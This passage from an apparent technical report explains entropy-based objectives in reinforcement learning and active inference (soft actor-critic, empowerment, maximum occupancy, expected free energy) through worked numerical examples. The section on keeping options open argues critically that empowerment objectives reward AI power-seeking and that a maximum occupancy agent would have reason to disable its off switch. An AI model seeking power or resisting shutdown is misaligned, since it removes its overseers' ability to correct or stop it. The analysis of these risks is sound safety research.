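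Researchers use Brian Ziebart's 2010 principle of maximum causal entropy to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They look for the most random policy that matches what the people achieved on average. To measure randomness, they count only the entropy of each action, given what the agent knew when it acted, and exclude chance events in the environment. This is the quantity called "action entropy, added up over the errand" in the earlier comparison of four objectives for the delivery robot.

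Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the same entropy to the reward and lets the agent learn by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities. Its best-known algorithm is soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. One neural network learns the soft values of actions, and another learns to choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value.

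Soft actor-critic uses a uniform default, but this loses no generality. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a designer can move any other default into the reward. For example, an action with a default probability of 1 per cent gets an extra reward of (1/β) ln 0.01, or −4.6/β, and the entropy bonus supplies the rest of the penalty for departing from the default.

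### Control as inference, and why it expects good luck

Levine mainly discusses how to treat decision-making as statistical inference. He adds a variable to each time step that is either "optimal" or "not optimal", and sets the probability of "optimal" to exp(r), where r is the reward. Rewards must therefore be zero or negative, which subtracting a constant can ensure. The agent assumes that every step will be optimal and calculates the probability of each action given that assumption. When each action has only one possible result, these probabilities are exactly the soft Bellman policy, and algorithms for statistical inference can be used for planning.

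The calculation goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can take the street, worth 6 as before, or cross a frozen pond. One time in twenty, the ice holds and the parcel arrives early, which is worth 10. Otherwise the parcel sinks, which is worth 0. Crossing the pond has an expected utility of 0.5.

Subtracting 10 from every utility makes the street worth −4, so its probability of being optimal is exp(−4), or 0.018. On the pond, the ice holds with probability 0.05 and the result is then certain to be optimal, which contributes 0.05. The errands that end in the water add almost nothing. Given that the errand turned out optimal, the odds that the robot crossed the pond rather than took the street are 0.050 to 0.018. A robot that acts on this inference crosses the pond 73 per cent of the time, and it loses the parcel on nearly all of those crossings.

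The inference correctly describes the optimal errands in a large random sample, most of which would be lucky crossings. But conditioning on success changes the robot's beliefs about the ice as well as about its own actions, so the robot plans as if the ice would hold 99.9 per cent of the time. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe such an agent as treating the environment's move as its own.

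In the original units, the inference gives the pond a value of about 7.0, which is the utility of 10 for an early parcel minus a penalty of 3.0 nats for turning a one-in-twenty chance of firm ice into a certainty. In KL control this would be the right answer, because the robot could make the ice firm by accepting that penalty.

Levine fixes this by letting the inference change only the action probabilities, while the transition probabilities keep their real values. Under this restriction, the agent looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest, in KL divergence, to the one conditioned on success. This distribution follows the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary average over next states. The pond is then worth 0.5, and the robot crosses it 0.4 per cent of the time. It still crosses occasionally because of the entropy term, not because it misjudges the ice.

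### Randomness that does not explore

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how its environment works. When an agent has to learn this, its designers often hope that an entropy term will make it explore. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a very small problem to show how this can fail.

An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries action 2 once and then sticks with whichever action is best. At worst, it loses 3 by receiving −2 instead of 1 in a single round.

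An agent that follows the exponential rule hardly ever tries action 2. If +2 and −2 are equally likely, the action's expected reward is 0, and hundreds of other actions have a higher one. With 1,000 actions, β = 10 and a reward of 0.99 for the runners-up, the agent would try action 2 about once in 20 million rounds. Lowering β to 1 raises this to about once in 2,700 rounds, but even after discovering that action 2 pays 2, the agent would choose it only 0.3 per cent of the time.

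The agent's choices are random enough, but the randomness leads it to try 998 actions about which there is nothing to learn. Exploration depends on the agent's uncertainty about the world, but the exponential rule uses only the average reward of each action. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that the terms "optimality" and "posterior inference" make this easy to miss.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. Before each round, the agent draws one possible world at random, using the probabilities it currently assigns to them, and acts as if that world were real. In this example, it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it learns which world it is in, and its average total loss is 2.

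O'Donoghue and colleagues also show that a small change to the inference approach is enough. The resulting algorithm, K-learning, scores an unknown reward by the logarithm of the average of its exponential instead of by its plain average. At β = 10, this gives the untried action 2 a value of 1.93, so the agent tries it almost at once. The robot went onto the ice because it used the same formula. Its optimism about the ice never ends because each crossing is a new gamble, but an agent's optimism about an unknown, fixed reward lasts only until it has observed that reward. Still, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge, algorithms with plain entropy terms have performed well on problems where exploration is not the main difficulty.

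### Does the divergence measure the cost of thinking?

Ortega and Braun present the decision free energy as a theory of bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time and computing power decide. But computing the exact policy is no easier than finding the best option. To find the best of a million options, a program evaluates all of them and keeps the highest. To calculate Z and sample from the policy, it also evaluates all of them, then exponentiates, adds, divides and draws at random, so by this measure the bounded agent does more computation than the perfectly rational one.

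Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent samples instead of calculating Z, as the coin-tossing program does in the two-route example. In general, such a sampler draws an option from the default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility. For the options worth 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1, it needs 2.0 draws on average. If the list contained a million copies of each option, the sampler would still need 2.0 draws on average, while a program that checked every option would need three million evaluations. This is their main practical argument, and it is a good one for large, unstructured sets of options.

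However, the sampler needs U* in advance. If U* is set too low, the sampler draws from the wrong policy. If the designer sets U* to 10 in the same example to avoid this error, the average number of draws rises from 2 to about 5,950.

The divergence also sets only a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of draws. A divergence of 0.266 nats implies at least e^0.266, or 1.3, draws, but this sampler makes 2.0.

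Because of that logarithm, how well the divergence measures effort depends on how the machine searches. If one option in a thousand will do, a random search takes a thousand draws on average, and the divergence is 6.9 nats. If one in a million will do, the search takes a million draws, but the divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats. The divergence is a much better measure for searching a sorted list by halving it at each step, an example Gottwald and Braun mention, because a million entries take about twice as many steps as a thousand.

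Ortega and Braun also relate β to the number of random draws made by an agent that keeps the best option it has seen. They prove that the resulting distribution and the exponential policy converge exponentially fast as β and the number of draws grow. But they would have to converge anyway, because both end up putting all their probability on the best option. With few draws, the two distributions differ. Keeping the better of two draws from options worth 0, 1 and 2 gives probabilities of 0.111, 0.333 and 0.556, whereas the exponential policy with the same chance of the best option gives 0.153, 0.292 and 0.556. Keeping the better of two draws also uses only the ranking of the options, so raising the top utility from 2 to 200 would not change the first set of probabilities, but it would make the exponential policy almost deterministic.

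One result supports the bounded reading regardless of the machinery used to make decisions. Gottwald and Braun prove that as β rises, the exponential policy becomes less uncertain relative to its default by every measure in their broad class, not just by KL divergence. A higher β therefore means more decision-making by any of these measures. However, β does not determine how many seconds or joules a decision takes, and physical limits do not determine this either. At room temperature, the minimum work for one nat is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and real computers use many orders of magnitude more.

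### Entropy during training

An entropy or divergence term can also be used to stop an agent from settling on one behaviour before it has finished learning. This matters when researchers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They call it entropy collapse when a model's answers lose their variety early in training.

Suppose a model has two correct ways to answer a maths problem. It uses method A 30 per cent of the time and method B 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Every correct answer earns 1, so moving probability between A and B doesn't change expected reward. But policy gradient, the usual training method, initially raises A's score three times as fast as B's. This is because it adjusts each answer's score in proportion to both the answer's advantage over the average and its probability. A and B have the same advantage,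 but A is three times as likely.

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Reward only, stopped at 95% correct | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Optimum with a divergence penalty, β = 3.35 | 71% | 24% | 5% |

With reward alone, the ratio of A to B rises from 3:1 to about 11:1 by the time the model is right 95 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it is 24:1, and in the limit B disappears. A penalty for diverging from the original model keeps the ratio at 3:1, because the exponential formula multiplies the probabilities of equally good answers by the same factor.

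Losing B does no harm on this problem, but B might have been the method that works on harder ones. Losing variety can also stop learning. Many training methods draw several answers to the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, eight attempts are all identical 92 per cent of the time. Identical answers get the same score, so none is above average and none is reinforced. A model that almost always gives the same wrong answer is therefore slow to correct it.

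An entropy bonus can also lead an agent to a worse outcome, because it favours situations where precision doesn't matter over those where precision is needed. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a mountain ledge, worth 10, and a meadow, worth 6. Each route takes twenty steps, with ten steering commands available at every step. Any command works in the meadow, but only one is safe on the ledge, and any other ends the errand with no reward. If the robot earns 0.1 per nat of action entropy, steering at random through the meadow adds 0.1 × 20 × ln 10, or 4.6. The meadow is then worth 10.6, and the robot chooses it 99.8 per cent of the time.

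In language models, the number of options makes this worse. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may have 100,000 to choose from at each step. If one token is worth 1 and all the others 0, then with the same weight of 0.1 on entropy, the model picks the right token only 18 per cent of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the 99,999 wrong ones add up.

A trained default avoids the difficulty. If the default already gives the right token a probability of one half, the optimal policy under a divergence penalty with a weight of 0.1 makes about one error in 22,000. But the same penalty also keeps good answers rare when the default almost never gives them. If a complete answer is worth 1 but the default would give it once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy still gives it only about once in 45,000 attempts.

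## Path entropy as the whole objective

Every agent discussed so far has had a utility function, and entropy or divergence has only moderated how the agent pursues it. Some researchers drop the utility function and have the agent maximise the variety of its possible futures. To keep its futures varied, the agent must avoid situations where its options run out, so its behaviour can look purposeful to an observer rather than aimless.

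### Counting paths in a corridor

An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room with four exits that all lead back to the corridor. The other leads to a dead end, where the agent's only action is to stay. Going through a door or an exit takes one step.

Over two steps, four paths go through the room and one goes into the dead end and stays there. Path entropy reaches its maximum of ln 5 (1.609 nats) when all five paths are equally likely, so the agent should choose the room 80 per cent of the time. Choosing each door half the time would give 1.386 nats. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses the same rule in a model of group behaviour. If every future path is equally probable, the number of paths behind each option determines how likely the agent is to choose it.

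| Steps ahead | Paths through the room | Paths into the dead end | Chance of choosing the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 84 | 1 | 99% |

The objective includes no penalty for entering the dead end. An agent that looks one step ahead is indifferent to entering it, but one that looks six steps ahead almost never does.

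### State entropy

Path entropy is easy to confuse with the entropy of the states that an agent visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, maximise the second quantity:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The objective rewards varied states, not varied actions. A night guard who circles ten rooms in a fixed order spends a tenth of a long shift in each, so his state entropy is close to ln 10, or 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten rooms. His path entropy is zero because anyone who knows the route can predict every step.

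Path entropy and state entropy also require different algorithms. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) point out that a soft Bellman equation gives the policy with the highest path entropy if the reward for each action is the entropy of the random transition that follows it. State entropy has no such fixed reward. They describe maximizing it as a game in which a forecaster predicts which states the agent will visit, and the agent earns more reward for visiting states the forecaster considered unlikely.

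Hazan and colleagues' algorithm uses the temporary rewards of convex reinforcement learning, which favour rarely visited states. It repeatedly finds a good policy for the current rewards, adds that policy to a list, and updates the rewards. The agent then picks one policy from the list at random and follows it throughout. It can't average the policies' action probabilities instead, because state entropy is not a concave function of those probabilities.

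An agent makes two left-or-right choices and ends up in one of three bins, numbered by how often it went right. Two policies each make all three bins equally likely. Under the first, the agent goes right with probability 1/3 on its first choice. If it went right, it always goes right again, and if it went left, it tosses a fair coin for the second choice. The second policy is the same with left and right swapped. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at each decision gives the bins probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy from 1.099 to 1.082 nats. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which policy to follow for both choices, the bins remain equally likely.

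Researchers mostly use state entropy to prepare an agent for a later reward. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) describes exploration as a useful form of pretraining when no external reward is available. Other researchers go further and treat entropy as an explanation of intelligent behaviour.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose that intelligent behaviour might come from a physical force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures. They define the causal path entropy of a state x as the entropy of all the paths that the system might take from x over a period τ, and make the force proportional to its slope:

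S(x, τ) = −Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x)

F(x) = T ∇S(x, τ)

T sets the strength of the force. For a system that moves continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and a physical constant multiplies the entropy.

In their simulations, the force pushed a particle to the middle of its box. It also made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a third simulation, a large disc freed a small disc from a tube it could not enter by knocking another small disc into the tube. Their measure counts the paths of every disc, so freeing a stuck disc adds many possible paths. In a fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach.

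The physicist Hilbert Kappen, whose KL control appeared in the previous section, disputes the derivation in *Comment* (2013). He notes that path entropy is the sum of the noise entropy at each time step. In the published examples, the noise has the same strength everywhere, so every starting state has the same path entropy, the slope is zero, and there is no force. Similarly, a walker who tosses a fair coin at each step has 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 nats of path entropy over ten steps, wherever he starts. The corridor is different because the dead end offers fewer options than the room.

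The formula still fails when the time steps are made infinitely short. Halving the length of a step doubles the number of steps and lowers the entropy of each one by 0.35 nats for every noisy direction of movement, so the total falls without limit. A divergence from a reference motion would stay finite and could produce a force, but Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

He allows two exceptions. Walls that end a path on contact would make path entropy depend on position, but the original paper states that its walls reflect. Hidden variables might explain the tool and string puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. Kappen does not deny that the simulated objects moved as reported, so if he is right, something other than the stated formula must account for their movement. The boundaries are a plausible explanation, because Wissner-Gross and Freer say that the force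 vanishes when the dynamics are the same everywhere, and they confine the system to a bounded region to avoid this.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed another measure, empowerment, in 2005. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the formula:

E(s) = max I(A; O) = max [H(O) − H(O|A)]

A is a sequence of actions starting from state s, and O is what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information I measures how much the actions reveal about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. The first entropy term rewards a variety of outcomes, and the second subtracts the variety the agent does not control.

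When outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can bring about. Starting from the corridor, the agent can end up in only two places after two steps, the corridor or the dead end. Its two-step empowerment is therefore ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even though there are five paths. If the four exits led to four different gardens, its empowerment would rise to ln 5. But if the wind determined which garden the agent reached, its empowerment would fall back to ln 2, because the agent would control only whether it ended up in a garden or the dead end.

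Empowerment rewards available options, whether or not the agent uses them. The formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result does not depend on what the agent will do. Each state has a fixed score, and an agent that maximises its average empowerment has an ordinary utility function over states. This objective passes the mixture test. Causal path entropy is also a fixed score for each state once the system's dynamics are given. Both formulas contain entropies, but neither is a policy-dependent objective in the sense of this report, so neither qualifies for SatisfIA's exception for functions of a policy.

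Empowerment and causal entropic forcing are closely related. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) generalises empowerment by varying when the agent acts and when it observes the results. If the agent controls only the first action, the generalised measure becomes a version of causal entropic forcing that counts only the variety this action can influence.

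### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, do make the agent's own policy part of the objective. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. At each step, the agent earns the entropy of its own choice plus w times the entropy of whatever chance does next. The value of a state is then

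V(s) = ln Σ exp[w H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

The outer sum is over the actions a available in s, S′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its exponential term. A state has a value of zero if, from then on, the agent has only one available action at each step and nothing happens by chance.

If w is 0 and the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting, exp V is the number of paths, as in the corridor table. If the agent looks ahead forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it chooses the dead end about once in 700 visits to the corridor. With γ = 0.5, it does so on 26 per cent of visits.

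Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive entropy from three requirements. A rarer path must count for more, the measure must be smooth, and the occupancy of a long path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, for much the same reason that only a logarithm can measure the information needed to narrow down options in stages.

The equation resembles the soft Bellman equation with all rewards set to zero, but it has no default policy, which makes a large difference over several decisions. An agent that only minimises divergence from a uniform default chooses at random wherever it is, so it walks into the dead end half the time. Action entropy gives a higher score to places with more options, but the divergence cancels this advantage by subtracting ln n wherever there are n actions.

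| Objective | What it rewards | Depends on the agent's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | Spreading time evenly over states | Yes |
| Causal path entropy | Being where many different paths begin | No |
| Empowerment | Having many outcomes under control | No |
| Maximum occupancy | Varied actions and, if w is positive, unpredictable results | Yes |

### What the simulated agents did

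Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds, mostly with w = 0. In the first, an agent with nine possible moves lived in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. It lost a unit of energy at every step, and at zero energy it could never move again. They compared this agent with a random walker and with a reward-seeking agent that made occasional random moves, just often enough to match the first agent's lifespan.

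The maximum occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms, while the reward-seeking agent stayed near one food source and the random walker soon starved. When the maximum occupancy agent was low on energy, it went to food with little or no randomness. It had no reward for eating, but if it starved, it could no longer choose between actions.

In another world, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often teased the cat and led it round an obstacle before reaching the food. It ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded with 1 for each step it survived went clockwise about 90 per cent of the time.

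The researchers also simulated a cart with a hinged pole, ending the run if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright. A four-legged robot trained by soft actor-critic with no rewards learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump or spin. After the researchers added hunger and a food source, the robot went straight to the food and then wandered.

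Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extend the principle to an agent that can't observe its whole environment. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and learned whether a source held food only by going there. When it had more than half of its maximum energy, it explored and often switched between the sources. When it had less, it moved more directly towards food. Overall, it made 13.3 trips between the sources per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with similar randomness and a comparable lifespan.

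### The goal in the rules

The agents avoid death because it ends their future choices, but the designers decided what counts as death. If the run with the cart did not end when the pole fell, the agent would still have the same five ways to push or not push the cart, and choosing among them at random would give it ln 5, or 1.609 nats, at every step. With w = 0, it would have no reason to keep the pole up and would choose at random forever.

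Entropy can be rewritten as ln n minus the divergence from a uniform default, where n is the number of available actions, and this makes the goal explicit. An agent with nine moves while alive and one once dead gets a reward of ln 9, or 2.197, for each step it lives, less a penalty for departing from uniformly random behaviour. This is an expected-utility agent with a divergence penalty, a uniform default and an inverse temperature of 1. The designers set its utility function, which rewards survival, when they chose how many actions each state would have.

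Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that a reward function specifies what an agent should accomplish, while absorbing states, which an agent can never leave, specify what it should not do. An earlier version of their paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), calls absorbing states and internal states such as energy critical for generating interesting behaviour. The comparisons with survival-rewarded agents support the narrower claim that entropy adds variety to behaviour whose purpose comes from the absorbing states. Both kinds of agent had the same reason to stay alive, but only the maximum occupancy agents danced or ran in both directions.

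Kiefer has a different objection to treating death as a state with zero entropy. A dead body decays, and its matter can spread into the surroundings in many ways, so an agent that wanted physical states to be as varied as possible ought to find death attractive. The agent in the model avoids death only because its designers have separated an agent that acts from an environment that does not, and count only futures in which the agent still acts. The objection has less force when w is 0, because a corpse makes no choices. But it shows that "as many futures as possible" is undefined until someone specifies whose futures count and what makes two of them different.

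That decision can greatly affect the agent's behaviour in the corridor. Suppose the dead end contains a dial with ten positions, connected to nothing. If turning the dial counts as an action, then over three steps there are still 8 paths through the room but 10 × 10 = 100 into the dead end, so the agent chooses the dead end 93 per cent of the time. A designer can make that choice less likely by leaving the dial out of the model, or more likely by adding positions.

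The choice of horizon can introduce a goal in the same way. Wissner-Gross and Freer obtained interesting behaviour only when τ was longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the two food sources are eight moves apart, but the empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead. It settled near one source partly because the other was beyond its horizon.

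### The attraction of noise

Randomness in the environment can give an agent varied states without any effort. Suppose an agent can wander through ten rooms or watch a television that shows one of 1,000 pictures at random at each step. If the picture counts as part of the state, there are 1,010 states, and an agent that maximises state entropy spends 99 per cent of its time watching television. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

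Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a version of it by making one of their four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a higher w spent more time in the noisy room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably reach food from it. In the cart simulation, half of the track was noisy, so pushes sometimes failed there, and agents with w = 0 avoided that half.

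Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the noise threatens survival. A harmless television next to a full refrigerator would still attract any agent with a positive w. Setting w to 0 removes the attraction. A negative w penalises unpredictable results, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as an approximation to empowerment. An empowerment agent would value a remote control but not random pictures, because it doesn't control the pictures.

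### Keeping options open as a pursuit of power

Some advocates of empowerment claim that it is nearly immune to Goodhart's law. They argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as money, knowledge and staying in operation. As agents become more capable, their behaviour is supposed to converge on gaining control over the future. Empowerment measures that control, so in their view it should be the best available proxy for a goal that nobody can write down.

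The argument shows at most that agents with different goals want the same means. A doctor and an arsonist may both want a car, but other people care about what each uses it for. An agent that values only its options has no reason to give any up to achieve something else. The simulated empowerment agents behaved much like this. In the four rooms, they moved back and forth between food and the middle of a room, from where they could reach the most squares. On the cart, they kept the pole upright, where a small push could send it either way.

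Empowerment can also fail in the way proxies usually do. Suppose an assistant tries to maximise the one-step empowerment of a woman in a room with a 1,000-channel television and one door to the street. She can bring about 1,001 outcomes. Locking the door reduces her empowerment from 6.909 to 6.908 nats, and adding one more channel makes up the loss. A longer horizon would count everything she could do in the street, but the computation required grows quickly. With five possible moves, there are 3,125 sequences of five actions and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ruled out ten steps for this reason. Even advocates of empowerment concede that practical approximations of it may be subject to Goodhart's law.

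The more serious objection is that this objective directly rewards an agent for seeking power. Other agents may seek power because it helps them reach a goal, and some goals need very little of it, but for an empowerment agent more control is always better. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* drew the same conclusion about causal entropic forces, presenting the theory as an explanation of both how to build an AI and how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

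Maximum occupancy has a similar problem with off switches. A switched-off agent has no further choices, so being off is an absorbing state with zero value. If the dead end in the corridor is where staff switch robots off, the agent with γ = 0.9 goes there about once in 700 visits. It would also have a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The designers could reduce this incentive by giving the off state a high value, but that would mean writing a utility function by hand.

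### Giving the power to people

One response is to have an AI maximise human empowerment instead of its own. Advocates expect such an AI to empower itself first and humanity afterwards. During the first stage, people could not easily distinguish it from an AI seeking power for itself, and they could not safely wait for the second stage to find out.

Even an assistant that doesn't seek power for itself has to decide whom to empower. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants in small grid worlds with more than one person. An assistant that maximised one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Maximising both people's joint empowerment reduced this harm but also lowered the rewards of the person the assistant was meant to help.

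Suppose two people can each reach six places, and an assistant can move a heavy cabinet. Moving it would let the first person reach nine places but leave the second with only two. The first person's empowerment would rise from 1.79 to 2.20 nats, and the second person's would fall from 1.79 to 0.69. An assistant that maximises only the first person's empowerment would move the cabinet, but one that maximises the sum would leave it alone, because the total would drop from 3.58 to 2.89.

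However, the sum does not always protect the second person. If another position let the first person reach 40 places but shut the second in a single room, the total would be ln 40 + ln 1, or 3.69 nats. The assistant would then imprison the second person to give the first more choice.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure that addresses this problem. They define power as the ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, and combine people's long-term power in a way that penalises inequality and risk. The measure also allows for social norms and the limits of human rationality. They want an AI to maximise it only softly, which makes better actions more likely without making the best one certain. They suggest that such an objective might be beneficial and safer than one based directly on utility.

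Counting goals instead of outcomes would help the woman with the television, because 1,000 channels serve few goals that the street doesn't also serve. But somebody must still decide which goals to include and how to weigh one person's power against another's. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the working hypothesis of Heitzig's own project, SatisfIA, which rules out maximising a quantity that describes the world. People's power is such a quantity, so an AI that maximised this measure without the softening would violate the hypothesis.

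## Expected free energy in active inference

Active inference agents have explicit goals, unlike the agents in the last section, whose goals came indirectly from the rules of their simulated worlds. Their designers write these goals as a probability distribution instead of a utility function. If the distribution gives "fed" a probability of 0.95 and "hungry" 0.05, the agent acts as though it expected to be fed and had to make that come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference from his free energy principle, a broader claim about all systems that persist.

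The theory uses two quantities called free energy. Variational free energy scores beliefs about what the agent has already observed, and expected free energy scores plans. Both differ from the decision free energy defined earlier, although the formulas look alike. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, attribute the resemblance to a shared form, an energy plus or minus a multiple of an entropy. Decision free energy expresses a trade-off between utility and uncertainty, whereas active inference measures how far an agent's beliefs and behaviour deviate from a reference model.

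### Variational free energy

Suppose the delivery robot is in the park and can't see whether the ground is muddy. It initially gives mud a probability of 20 per cent. Its wheel sensor reports slipping 90 per cent of the time in mud and 10 per cent of the time on dry ground, and it now reports slipping. The probability of mud and a slipping report is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of dry ground and a slipping report is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the probability of mud is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent.

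With two possible states this is easy, but a realistic model has far too many states to add up. The agent can instead choose a belief q of some convenient form and adjust it to lower the variational free energy:

F[q] = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o,s)] = D(q‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and p is the agent's model of how states produce observations. The last term is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on q, so lowering F by changing q lowers the divergence between q and the Bayesian posterior p(s|o). The agent can do this without knowing the posterior, because the middle expression contains only its own belief and model.

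| Belief in mud | Variational free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.863 |
| 50% | 1.427 |
| 69% | 1.347 |
| 90% | 1.471 |

The minimum of F is 1.347, which is −ln 0.26, the surprise of a slipping report. F is never below the surprise because a divergence is never negative. If the belief is restricted to a convenient form that excludes the exact answer, for instance by treating related variables as independent, the minimum stays above the surprise and the belief is only approximately right.

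*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes another way to split F, into inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy is the average surprise of the observation given each state, and complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the old one. At the minimum of F, the robot's inaccuracy is 0.781 nats and its complexity is 0.566 nats. Complexity has the same form as the penalty for leaving a default policy, with the old belief in place of the default policy.

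### Scoring a plan

A planning agent has no observation to put into this formula yet, so it has to predict what each plan would lead to. A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "left, left, forward". The active inference literature usually calls this a policy, although elsewhere a policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the current state.

The expected free energy of a plan has three parts, and lower is better:

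G = D(q(s)‖p*(s)) + E[H(o|s)] − E[information gain]

The first part of expected free energy is risk, the divergence of the predicted states q(s) from the preference distribution p*(s), which encodes the agent's goals. If the agent prefers "fed" with probability 0.95, a plan certain to leave it hungry has a risk of −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A plan that feeds it with probability 0.80 has a risk of 0.14.

The second part is ambiguity, the average entropy of the observations each state would produce. A robot in thick fog faces high ambiguity because its camera could show almost anything wherever it is. A plan that keeps the robot where its sensors give predictable readings scores better.

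The third part, called novelty, is how much the agent expects to learn about its model of the world. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of two gates is open. A reliable notice board would give it ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. A board that is right 75 per cent of the time would give 0.131 nats, and a board it has already read would give nothing. This term has a minus sign, so learning makes a plan more attractive.

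A second common version places the preferences on observations instead of states. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes this G as risk plus ambiguity and, equivalently, as the average surprise of the observations under the preference distribution minus the information they give about hidden states. The two forms are equal because that information is the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity.

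### From scores to probabilities

The agent turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential rule from earlier sections, which this literature calls a softmax:

P(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G)

The result is a probability distribution over fixed sequences, and it maximises decision free energy if the utility is −G, β is 1 and the default is uniform.

Many versions also subtract each plan's variational free energy, F, which measures how well the plan accounts for the observations so far. Kiefer asks whether using both G and F counts the same thing twice, and answers that G supplies a prior belief about which plans the agent will follow, which F then updates with evidence, as in Bayes' rule.

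A distribution over fixed action sequences is less flexible than a policy. Suppose a corridor leads at random to a red or a blue door, and each door needs a different key press. Either fixed sequence fails half the time, but a policy that presses the key matching the door always works. An agent that replans at every step can still press the right key when it reaches the door. But when it decides whether to enter the corridor, it expects to fail half the time, so it may stay out.

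### Matching preferences and maximising them

Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a good outcome and 0.1 to a bad one. The careful plan always produces the good outcome, while the careless plan produces the bad outcome one time in ten. Nothing is hidden and there is nothing to learn, so only risk matters.

The careful plan has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The careless plan has a risk of zero, because its outcomes match the preference distribution exactly. Under the softmax, the agent therefore chooses the careless plan 53 per cent of the time.

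An agent that maximised the average logarithm of its preferences would do the opposite. That average is −0.105 for the careful plan. For the careless plan it is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303), or −0.325. Expanding the divergence shows where the difference comes from:

D(q‖p*) = −Σ q(s) ln p*(s) − H(q)

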